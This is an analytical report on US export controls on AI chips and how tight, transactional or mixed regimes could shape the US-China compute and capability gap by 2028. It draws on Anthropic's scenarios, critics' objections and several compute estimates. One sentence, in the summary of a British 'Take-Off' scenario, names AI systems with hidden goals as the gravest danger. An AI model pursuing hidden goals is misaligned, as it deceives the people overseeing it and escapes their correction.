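# The US-China AI balance in 2028 under tight and loose export controls

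## US chip export controls and the regimes they could become

Export controls require sellers to get their government's permission before supplying certain goods, software or know-how to certain foreign buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips. In November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Washington has both loosened and tightened the limits, and could do either again before 2028. The access it allows will affect how much computing power Chinese developers have, which in turn will affect how capable their models are, which countries adopt them and what the Chinese military can do with them.

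In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) conclude that US policy has not chosen among three possible aims for the controls. These are to cap Chinese capability, to slow its growth, or merely to shape the conditions under which it grows. The choice affects any judgement about 2028, since if China trailed by a steady year, the controls would have succeeded in slowing its growth but failed to cap its capability.

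### What an AI chip does, and why a government can control it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer's computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly. Running the finished model uses the parameters to calculate an answer without changing them. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that this work suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built for video game graphics that can do a great many multiplications at once. "Compute" is the usual word for this computing power, whether measured in chips, operations per second or electrical power.

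Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of these chips, linked together for weeks or months. Running it takes fewer chips per user, but the total grows with the number of users. Both training and running depend on memory, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that advanced AI chips need, has therefore become a bottleneck and worth controlling separately.

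Governments can stop chips at a border more easily than algorithms, because the best chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips for other firms), manufactures nearly all the leading designs. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Because TSMC and ASML are not American, the United States relies partly on persuading allies and partly on the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a critical history, Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, describes how that rule drew Taiwan into the contest and how related provisions drew in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The small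 number of suppliers gives both the United States and these other governments leverage.

### Licences and total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export licence is its permission for a particular sale. How much a licence requirement restricts sales depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each one. Much of the policy since 2022 has consisted of moving products between these two standards. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names firms to which sales need a licence.

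BIS decides which chips fall under the rules by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200, one generation behind Blackwell, performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a vendor cannot change the figure by quoting a different precision. The main threshold for control is 4,800, just below the TPP of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

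TPP does not account for memory, so Nvidia could build the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of only about 2,400 but fast memory. Triolo recounts that American officials came to see that the chip was very well suited to running models, though poorly suited to training them.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad rule on October 7, 2022. It covered advanced chips, the supercomputers built from them and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with modified chips that stayed within the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redrew the limits to catch those chips, and Nvidia responded to that second rule with the H20. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further controls on chipmaking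 equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made foundries check whose chips they were making. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the "AI Diffusion Rule", would have sorted the world's countries into tiers for the purchase of advanced chips, and it put the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

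Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the chip and should expect to be refused one. Three months later the administration let sales resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

A larger loosening came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents, up to a TPP of 21,000, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions on volume, testing and end users. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That figure compares individual chips, not the number China gets, and it counts as "uncontrolled" a chip that still needs a licence.

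US export approvals are a poor guide to how many chips China received. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). All four of the Chinese companies that the committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). In July, the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Beijing also affected how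 many chips arrived. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved imports selectively and sometimes required buyers to take Chinese chips as well.

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four main changes. Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered firms. They also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Foundries have fewer ways to clear a chip from a designer BIS has not approved. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

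Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

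Morrison Foerster read the whole sequence as steady expansion "in fits and starts". In Triolo's view, the policy never defined "advanced", so the threshold kept moving. The 2022 rule set it for logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation, when leading factories were already producing at 7 and 5. The two readings are compatible, and neither gives much reason to expect stable rules. BIS can also loosen or tighten controls quickly, because the 2018 statute exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. It used this exemption to loosen them in January and tighten them in November.

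### Five things to control, and three regimes

The rules act on five things. The first and most familiar is finished chips. The second is chipmaking equipment and memory, which determine what China can build for itself. The third is foundry services, which Chinese designers need to have their chips made abroad. The fourth is remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre elsewhere over a network. The fifth is model access, which covers the weights of American models and the outputs they provide to paying users. A rival can train its own model on those outputs, a practice called distillation.

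*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, describes two opposed courses for Washington and a "muddled path" between them. In the transactional course, Washington steers Chinese demand for compute to large American cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity under supervision. In the other, it cuts off China's access to rented and smuggled chips and withdraws the H200 licences. Both courses mainly concern chips and remote access, but the same logic applies to equipment, foundries and models, where the bills now before Congress give some idea of what tightening would mean.

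| What is controlled | Tight controls | Transactional controls | Mixed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | BIS refuses advanced chips, withdraws H200 licences and shuts smuggling routes | BIS licenses some advanced chips in return for revenue, leverage or concessions | BIS licenses some grades and refuses the best; approvals shift with politics and smuggling continues |
| Equipment and memory | The United States and its allies restrict both, to the same standard | Existing limits stay, or ease as part of a bargain | US limits stay; allies match them in part |
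| Foundry services | Foundries turn away advanced Chinese designs | Foundries may serve approved Chinese customers | Screening rules exist; enforcement is uneven |
| Remote access | Chinese firms cannot rent advanced chips, abroad or in the United States | Chinese firms rent from licensed American providers | Some routes need a licence; others stay open |
| Model access | Government and laboratories together block Chinese use and distillation | Chinese customers buy access on agreed terms | Laboratories set many of the limits; government acts piecemeal |

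A transactional regime and lax enforcement work against each other, though they are easy to confuse. A Chinese firm that can get smuggled chips, or rent them from an unsupervised data centre in Malaysia, has little reason to accept American terms. Rhodium Group therefore treats closing these routes as a precondition of both courses.

In early December 2026, US policy was mixed and moving towards tight controls. The United States still banned sales of its best chips to China, and the November rule had narrowed access to foundries and to chips rented abroad. On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Parekh (2026) describes American laboratories and Washington acting against distillation that same month in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter. But the government still reviewed H200 sales case by case, and data centres already serving Chinese firms had 90 days to obtain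 a licence. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Congress may close some of these gaps. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export-control law. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) lists Senate proposals to review chip licences, track chips after sale and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on equipment. On the day BIS issued the November rule, President Trump said that relations with China were very good and that he understood both sides of the argument. Rhodium Group thinks the muddled path is the most likely outcome, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House keep the administration from committing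 either way.

### The compute gap, and why 2028

The usual way to compare regimes is by the compute gap, which is US compute divided by the compute available to Chinese firms. The gap depends heavily on whether one counts only the chips added that year or the installed base, meaning all the chips in service. Suppose American firms have 100 units of compute in service and Chinese firms have 20, a fivefold gap. The next year, American firms add another 100 units, while Chinese firms, newly cut off, add 5. The gap is then twentyfold in new chips but eightfold in the installed base (200 units to 25).

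A policy's effect appears first in new chips, but the installed base is the better guide to what developers can train this year. Rhodium Group uses the installed base, comparing the chips in the United States with all those Chinese firms can reach, including chips they rent elsewhere. Old chips add less computing power to such a total than their number suggests. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a three-year-old chip has less than a quarter of the speed of a new one. A country's total therefore consists largely of what it bought recently, and an effective cut-off should be clearly visible within two or three years.

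That is one reason to look at 2028. It leaves two years for the November 2026 rule to affect the installed base, yet most of the factories and data centres that will matter by then already exist or are under construction. The year is also the last full one of the current presidential term, and the one in which Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, set its published scenarios.

Some people consider the date more important. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls tie the window to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which they expect to give an advantage to whoever has the most compute when it gets under way. Huang regards recursive self-improvement as a further step in ordinary development, in which case 2028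 has no special importance.

Most published work on 2028 and the years around it consists of scenarios, which describe how wide the gap between the US and China would be if the controls took a certain form and China's factories performed a certain way. Unlike a forecast, a scenario includes no claim that those conditions will hold, or how likely they are. Rhodium makes a forecast when it calls the muddled path the most likely.

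## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 and what they assume

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a policy paper with two scenarios, one in which the United States tightens its export controls and one in which it does not. The company published it on May 14, while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip licences and cloud access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic wrote it to persuade, and it ends with requests to policymakers.

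The paper divides the competition into four fronts. Anthropic considers intelligence, meaning which country builds the most capable models, the most important because it drives both military power and sales. Domestic adoption is how well a country uses AI in its own businesses and government. Global distribution is how widely the rest of the world uses a country's chips, data centres and models. Anthropic names but does not examine the fourth front, resilience, which is the ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. It concedes that a country could be behind on intelligence and still come out ahead if it adopted AI faster at home and sold it more cheaply abroad.

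### A long lead and a short one

The two scenarios differ most in the capability lead, which is how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. In May 2026, Anthropic put that lead at several months or more.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls, funded enforcement and disrupted distillation. The American lead in 2028 is 12 to 24 months and growing, so China does not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. American companies and agencies use the time to repair their software before Chinese hackers have comparable tools. Chinese AI firms hardly compete outside a small group of autocracies. Anthropic expects the lead to reinforce itself as allies and talented researchers join the leader, the market for American AI grows, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing in talks on AI governance and trade.

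In the second scenario, the gaps in export controls stay open or Washington loosens the rules further. China's chip industry is still weak, but its models are only a few months behind American ones, close enough for competition on the other fronts to matter. Beijing pushes AI into industry, government and the military faster than its rivals do, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, offering cheap but second-tier models. These data centres run on older Chinese chips, which China can spare for export because its own developers use American chips that they have bought under licence, smuggled or rented.

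Anthropic's short announcement of the paper describes Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in the paper's full scenario they are slightly behind.

Each scenario also combines policies on chips, rented compute, chipmaking equipment and distillation, so comparing them cannot show how much any one measure would contribute. Neither scenario matches the mixed policy of December 2026, which limited rented chips, as Anthropic had asked, but left H200 sales to case-by-case review. Both scenarios also omit the transactional regime that Rhodium Group describes.

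### Seven assumptions

Anthropic's case for tight controls depends on seven claims. The italics after each give the sections that test it.

1. Compute is the binding constraint on Chinese developers. Anthropic grants that they have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that these count for little without enough chips. It does not expect better algorithms to make up the shortage, because finding them takes many experiments, which themselves need compute. (*How much computing power each regime leaves China*; *How a compute gap becomes a gap in model capability*)

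2. China cannot make enough chips of its own by 2028. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in total processing performance. The estimate covers each year's new chips, not the installed base. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, and also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. (*How many AI chips China can make itself*)

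3. The United States can close the loopholes and keep them closed. Anthropic has in mind smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and gaps in the limits on chipmaking equipment and its servicing. (*Smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad*; *Whether either regime can last until 2028*)

4. Distillation matters, and policy can curb it. In a July 2026 statement that Anthropic published, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put a ceiling on the effect: distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. (*Chinese access to American models*)

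5. Transformative AI arrives by about 2028. Anthropic's image for it is a "country of geniuses in a data center". It expects AI's growing role in building new models to speed its arrival. (*How a compute gap becomes a gap in model capability*; *What the evidence supports about 2028*)

6. Capability turns quickly into military and market power. Anthropic says that a government could field a new capability in targeting or hacking within weeks, and that the best models drive sales. (*Whose AI other countries adopt, and whose standards follow*; *Military and cyber uses*)

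7. A lead makes safety cooperation easier. Anthropic expects companies in a close race to release models without proper precautions, and governments to put off regulation for fear of falling behind. It thinks talks with Beijing go best when the United States is well ahead. (*Safety rules and US-China agreements*)

The claims about chips, loopholes and distillation support the prediction of a long US lead, while those about timing, power and safety support the view that such a lead would matter a great deal. A reader could accept that tight controls would put China two years behind and still doubt that this would matter much.

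The claims also depend on one another. Distillation takes compute, so Anthropic expects a chip shortage to hamper it too. China's low chip output limits its developers only while they cannot get foreign chips by other routes.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an earlier analysis by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, questions whether national chip totals are the right measure. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips in service and China 4.6 million. But Beijing could pool its chips so that at least one laboratory came close to the leading American ones, whose largest training runs then used about 100,000. Harithas thought China could keep this up as runs grew to several hundred thousand chips or perhaps a million, but not once they took several million, which might happen by 2030.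 If so, one Chinese laboratory could be near the frontier in 2028 while the rest of the country was short of compute for running models. China would then be strong on intelligence but weak on adoption and distribution, roughly the reverse of the danger in Anthropic's second scenario.

### What Anthropic and Nvidia stand to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and limits on its Chinese competitors would protect that business. Many of those competitors publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Fortune (2026) described distillation as a threat to Anthropic's competitive edge that is outside the scope of export controls. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told the magazine, referring to the interface that connects customers' software to a model. In its paper, Anthropic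 asks Congress to make clear that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, which would give the company a protection that export controls do not.

Anthropic also has a great deal of money at stake. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares bases its business plan on recursive self-improvement and discloses roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Cheap rivals of similar quality would make those commitments harder to pay. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that competitors in less regulated regions could innovate and grow faster, as Zhou (2026) points out in *The China Clause*. But it also warns that new American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China.

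Amodei denies that Anthropic wants protection from competition. In the July statement, he responded to reports that US officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. He opposed such a ban, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that the greatest danger might come from models trained in secret for the Chinese military. His opposition is some evidence of good faith, since a ban would have removed low-priced competitors from Anthropic's home market. But the measures he does support, on chips and distillation, would hinder many of the same competitors.

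Nvidia would profit from looser rules. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, says in a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), that American chip companies favor restricting only the most advanced products. They worry that if Chinese firms cannot buy American chips, those firms will switch to domestic ones sooner, and the American companies will lose revenue, market share and influence over technical standards.

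Each company's prediction about the controls thus supports the policy that would help its own sales. That is a reason to look for other evidence, though it does not make either prediction wrong.

### Ding's objections

About two weeks after Anthropic's paper came out, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, criticized it in an issue titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding disputes seven of the paper's premises, including some about economic adoption, armed forces and safety. The two with the widest consequences are that a short window will decide the competition and that only two outcomes are possible.

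Ding argues that the predicted date keeps moving back. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027. The 2026 paper gives 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard throughout that time that such AI was two years away. Anthropic has a partial defence, because it wrote that it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with an arrival in 2027.

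The date matters because the main benefit of the controls, a handicap for Chinese developers, comes early, while the drawbacks build up slowly as China develops its own advanced chips and suppliers reorganise to escape American jurisdiction. If AI changes the balance of power by 2028, the early benefit may outweigh the drawbacks. Ding thinks the change is more likely to take ten years or more. Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that each spread slowly through economies and armies because organisations had to change to use it.

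Ding sees signs of the same thing in AI. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent their Fridays, for a time, cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redefine their jobs around directing and checking AI agents. A whole economy or army would need far longer to adjust.

Since Ding wrote, the evidence on capability has supported those who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow. Todd, whose forecast was bolder than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize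 problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that AI had found to one of those problems. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but what they promised in six months generally arrived in six to 18.

When the research group Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and fairly close on most other benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

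These results weaken Ding's joke that AI is always two years away more than they weaken the argument that technologies spread slowly. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that none has appeared. Recursive self-improvement could break the historical pattern. Ding acknowledges this possibility but responds only with the OpenAI example. A reader complained below the essay that this was dismissive, and Todd's figures make that complaint stronger than it was in May.

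Ding's other main objection is that Anthropic presents its own programme and authoritarian rule as the only options. Ding argues that China keeping pace in AI would not by itself entrench repression around the world, and compares Anthropic's argument to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. Ding quotes the legal scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet infrastructure makes governments more repressive if they were not already inclined that way.

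Ding also doubts that the world will divide neatly into American and Chinese AI, since products already mix the two. Perplexity, an American company, lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot and used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove censorship.

### Other published futures

Ding suggests sketching more likely alternatives, and several groups have published scenarios that end differently. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials test their policies, describes five scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In these, the speed of technical progress determines much of what export controls determine in Anthropic's scenarios.

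In the British "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows after 2028 and developers compete more on price and applications. This suits China, which has abundant energy and manufacturing capacity. The United States keeps a narrow lead, cyber defences generally keep up with attacks, and near-parity with China does not lead to an authoritarian order. According to the scenario, slow progress would also make China more likely to overtake the United States later. A long American lead may therefore depend on AI continuing to improve quickly, whatever the export rules are.

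"Open Frontier" describes a lasting split into American and Chinese spheres of influence. Open-weight models nearly match closed ones, and Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, much as in Anthropic's second world, but for nearly the opposite reason. Export controls and conflict in East Asia have made compute scarce, and businesses turn to open-weight models because those models need less of it. If scarcity has this effect, tight controls could help Chinese models spread abroad while slowing their development at home.

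Another British scenario, "Take-Off", supports Anthropic's fear of a close race. In it, the United States controls the best systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety. The most serious danger comes from AI systems with hidden goals, and American leadership does not prevent it.

Two scenarios feature international agreement. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sets out five possible futures. In "Diplomacy", worries about safety lead governments to cooperate, but innovation slows and enforcement is fragile, according to a summary by AI World. This is the closest of these scenarios to a negotiated slowdown. In the British scenario "Augmented Growth", dangerous incidents push allies to agree on safety standards while AI keeps advancing quickly. Other countries comply only in part, and their compliance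 remains hard to check. In both scenarios governments cooperate because AI has alarmed them, whereas Anthropic relies on an American lead to get Beijing to negotiate.

Cai, the Fudan professor, thinks more American pressure on Chinese models could turn a race to catch up with closed American models into a contest between open-source ecosystems, where the speed and reach of adoption would matter alongside peak capability. In Cai's view, pressure raises costs first and encourages domestic substitutes later, but Cai does not assume that it makes China stronger. If China only duplicates existing work, the pressure could entrench the gap.

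The American scholar Gary Marcus expects rough parity, with the lead changing hands. Asked about this view, the Chinese academic Cai agreed that models spread easily but said that chips, compute and military applications remain scarce, a position close to Anthropic's. Cai calls advanced chips China's most conspicuous bottleneck and thinks the two countries can cooperate only on limited issues, such as human control over nuclear weapons and warnings about serious AI accidents.

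Beijing's decisions could disrupt either of Anthropic's scenarios. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, considers what might happen if a Chinese laboratory matched Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed Washington. The laboratory might publish its model's weights immediately. Beijing might instead give ministries and trusted companies access first and others later, or it might keep the full model for the state and release only a weakened version to the public.

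Of the four newsletter contributors who gave probabilities, two thought staged access most likely (65% and 45%), one rated it equal with open release (45% each), and one put state secrecy first (45%). If Beijing chose secrecy, China could be near the frontier without its best models spreading through low prices, and foreigners trying to measure the American lead would see only weaker versions of them.

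## How much computing power each regime leaves China

Chinese developers get compute from four sources: chips that Chinese firms make, chips they import under an American licence, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in data centres elsewhere. The total is a sum:

*compute available to Chinese firms = domestic chips + licensed imports + smuggled chips + rented chips*

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up these sources and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, the Nvidia chip released in 2022.) Domestic and rented chips make up most of the total. For comparison, ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading chip designers have produced 20 million H100-equivalents in all.

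Roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict chip controls. That would be about 15 million H100-equivalents, or about five times China's installed base. But ChinaTalk's range puts the gap anywhere from 3x to 8x, so the starting point for any 2028 scenario is very uncertain.

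Tight controls end licensed imports and chip rentals and limit smuggling to what enforcement misses, so Chinese developers depend on domestic chips and the foreign ones they already have. Transactional controls also reduce smuggling, but they increase chip rentals and perhaps licensed imports. Mixed controls leave all four sources partly open.

Some sources of computing power respond to export controls faster than others. A cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer in a day. Chips already in a Chinese data centre, smuggled or not, keep working for years, and tight controls can only stop China from adding more. Building new chip factories takes longest.

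### Rhodium Group's estimates for 2027 and 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how transactional and tight export controls would change the gap between US and Chinese installed computing power. Under transactional controls, the gap peaks at 7x in 2027 and then narrows. Under tight controls, it grows from 6x to 12x in 2027. By 2030, the gap also depends heavily on how much China's own output of AI chips grows.

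| Compute gap in 2030 (installed base) | Weak domestic ramp | Strong domestic ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional controls | 5x | 3x |
| Tight controls | 17x | 5x |

A 5x gap in computing power between the United States and China appears under both regimes. It could occur under loose controls if the United States rents chips to China and China fails to build up its own chip industry, or under tight controls that cut China off after its industry has succeeded.

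Critics of tight controls, including Jensen Huang, argue that such controls would speed up China's chip industry. If they are right, tight controls bring the strong ramp, transactional controls bring the weak one, and the gap in 2030 is 5x either way. The Institute for Progress thinks Chinese output depends mainly on the equipment and memory that China can get. If so, the ramp would be about the same under either regime, and tight controls would leave a gap between 1.7 and 3.4 times as wide as under transactional controls.

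Even if the ratio were 5x under both regimes, the two countries' positions would depend on which regime was in place. Under transactional controls, much of China's compute would be in data centres run by American companies, and Washington could order those companies to switch it off. Under tight controls, China would own the chips and know how to make more.

If the US stock in 2030 is 100 units, China has 20 units without a strong ramp and 33 with one under transactional controls, compared with 6 and 20 under tight controls. A strong ramp and access to foreign chips therefore each add 13 or 14 units, whether or not China has the other. The underlying ratios are rounded, so the two increases may be less similar than they appear. But they suggest that in these scenarios American chips add to China's own output rather than replace it, which Huang's side disputes.

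The jump from 6x to 12x implies that China gets much of its compute from abroad. If the United States has 120 units, China has 20 at 6x and 10 at 12x, so half of China's usable compute came through the routes that tight controls closed. If every chip denied to China went to an American buyer instead, that share would still be 46%. It would be lower if the 6x figure describes an earlier year, because American purchases since then would account for part of the doubling.

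Most of that half would have to be rented compute or chips that had not yet arrived, because Washington cannot take back chips already in China. That is plausible, since King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's compute, which would make rented chips over a third of the total. Smuggling is the other large foreign source, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

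Rhodium Group's headline findings cover 2027 and 2030 but not 2028. If the gap in computing power changed at a steady yearly rate between those dates, it would be 5x or 6x in 2028 under transactional controls and between 9x and 13x under tight ones. The 9x figure is based on a strong ramp-up in Chinese output and is probably too low, since Rhodium expects that output to become the main factor only towards the end of the period. The choice of regime should therefore matter more than Chinese output in 2028, although the two matter about equally in the 2030 figures.

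### The gap in chips produced in 2026

Estimates that count only one year's new chips give much wider gaps. The best known come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, published in October 2025, when the Trump administration was considering sales of the B30A chip.

The B30A was to be half of a B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time, with one processor instead of two, four stacks of memory instead of eight, and about half the price. Halving a chip does little to hold back a developer who can link twice as many together. The institute calculated that a Chinese laboratory would pay only about 20% more than an American one for a training cluster of equal computing power.

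For 2026, the institute expected American-designed chips to total 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese ones 167,000. It assumed that 75% of the American chips not sold to China would go to the United States and the rest to its partners. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get about 5.2 million, 31 times China's total. In the other scenarios, the American lead depends on how many chips China gets and whether manufacturers can expand production to meet its orders.

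| American chips reaching China in 2026 | US advantage if production can expand | US advantage if production is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31x | 31x |
| 4% of planned output, all smuggled | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| Very large sales by the whole US industry | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

China makes so few chips that even a small amount of smuggling would have a large effect. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Smuggling 4% of American output would give China 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than the whole Chinese industry would produce, and would cut the gap by more than 60%.

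The export scenarios vary in plausibility. Nvidia earned 26% of its revenue in China before the 2022 controls, so sales on that scale have a precedent. To take the lead, China would have to buy 45% of everything the American industry sells, including chips from Google and Amazon, which generally rent theirs out rather than sell them. The institute calls that case extreme. None of the three export scenarios happened, because President Trump decided in November 2025 not to let China have Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300 and the B30A.

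The Institute for Progress's 31x and Rhodium Group's 12x both describe a strict policy, but they can both be right because only Rhodium counts rented compute and the chips that Chinese firms acquired before 2026. The 31x is best read as the ratio that the installed base would move toward over several years if a ban were perfectly enforced and China's factories did not improve.

### Why the number format changes the result

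The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 7, 2025) repeated the exercise for Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, the best of which is the H200. It estimated that the US advantage would be 21x to 49x with no exports and no smuggling. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce it to between 1.2x and 6.7x.

These ranges are wide largely because a chip's speed depends on how it stores numbers. FP8 uses eight bits for each number and FP4 uses four. Fewer bits allow faster arithmetic but cause more rounding errors. A B300 performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 15,000 trillion in FP4. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion in FP8 and cannot calculate in FP4. One B300 therefore matches 2.5 H200s for a developer who works in FP8, and 7.6 for one who can use FP4 throughout.

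The institute assumed that about 70% of new American compute could benefit from FP4. Tripling the speed of that 70% multiplies the American total by 2.4 and raises the US advantage over China from 21x to roughly 49x. China gains almost nothing because Huawei's chips cannot calculate in FP4, so only smuggled Blackwells would help.

The October paper gives a single figure, 31x, because it uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length. By that measure, a B300 equals about 3.8 H200s, so the 31x figure falls between the FP8 and FP4 results.

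The December paper's main text gives two ranges for the effect of H200 sales, 4.0x to 1.3x and 6.7x to 2.1x, and attributes the lower one to the use of FP4. This must be a mistake, because FP4 favours the country with more Blackwells and the lower range fits FP8.

At the end of 2025, FP8 was a more realistic basis for comparison than FP4. Industry experts told the Institute for Progress that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed to train models. OpenAI had used four-bit numbers in its open-weight GPT-OSS model, but mixed them with longer ones, so the chips had to calculate in FP8. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that could not train in four bits.

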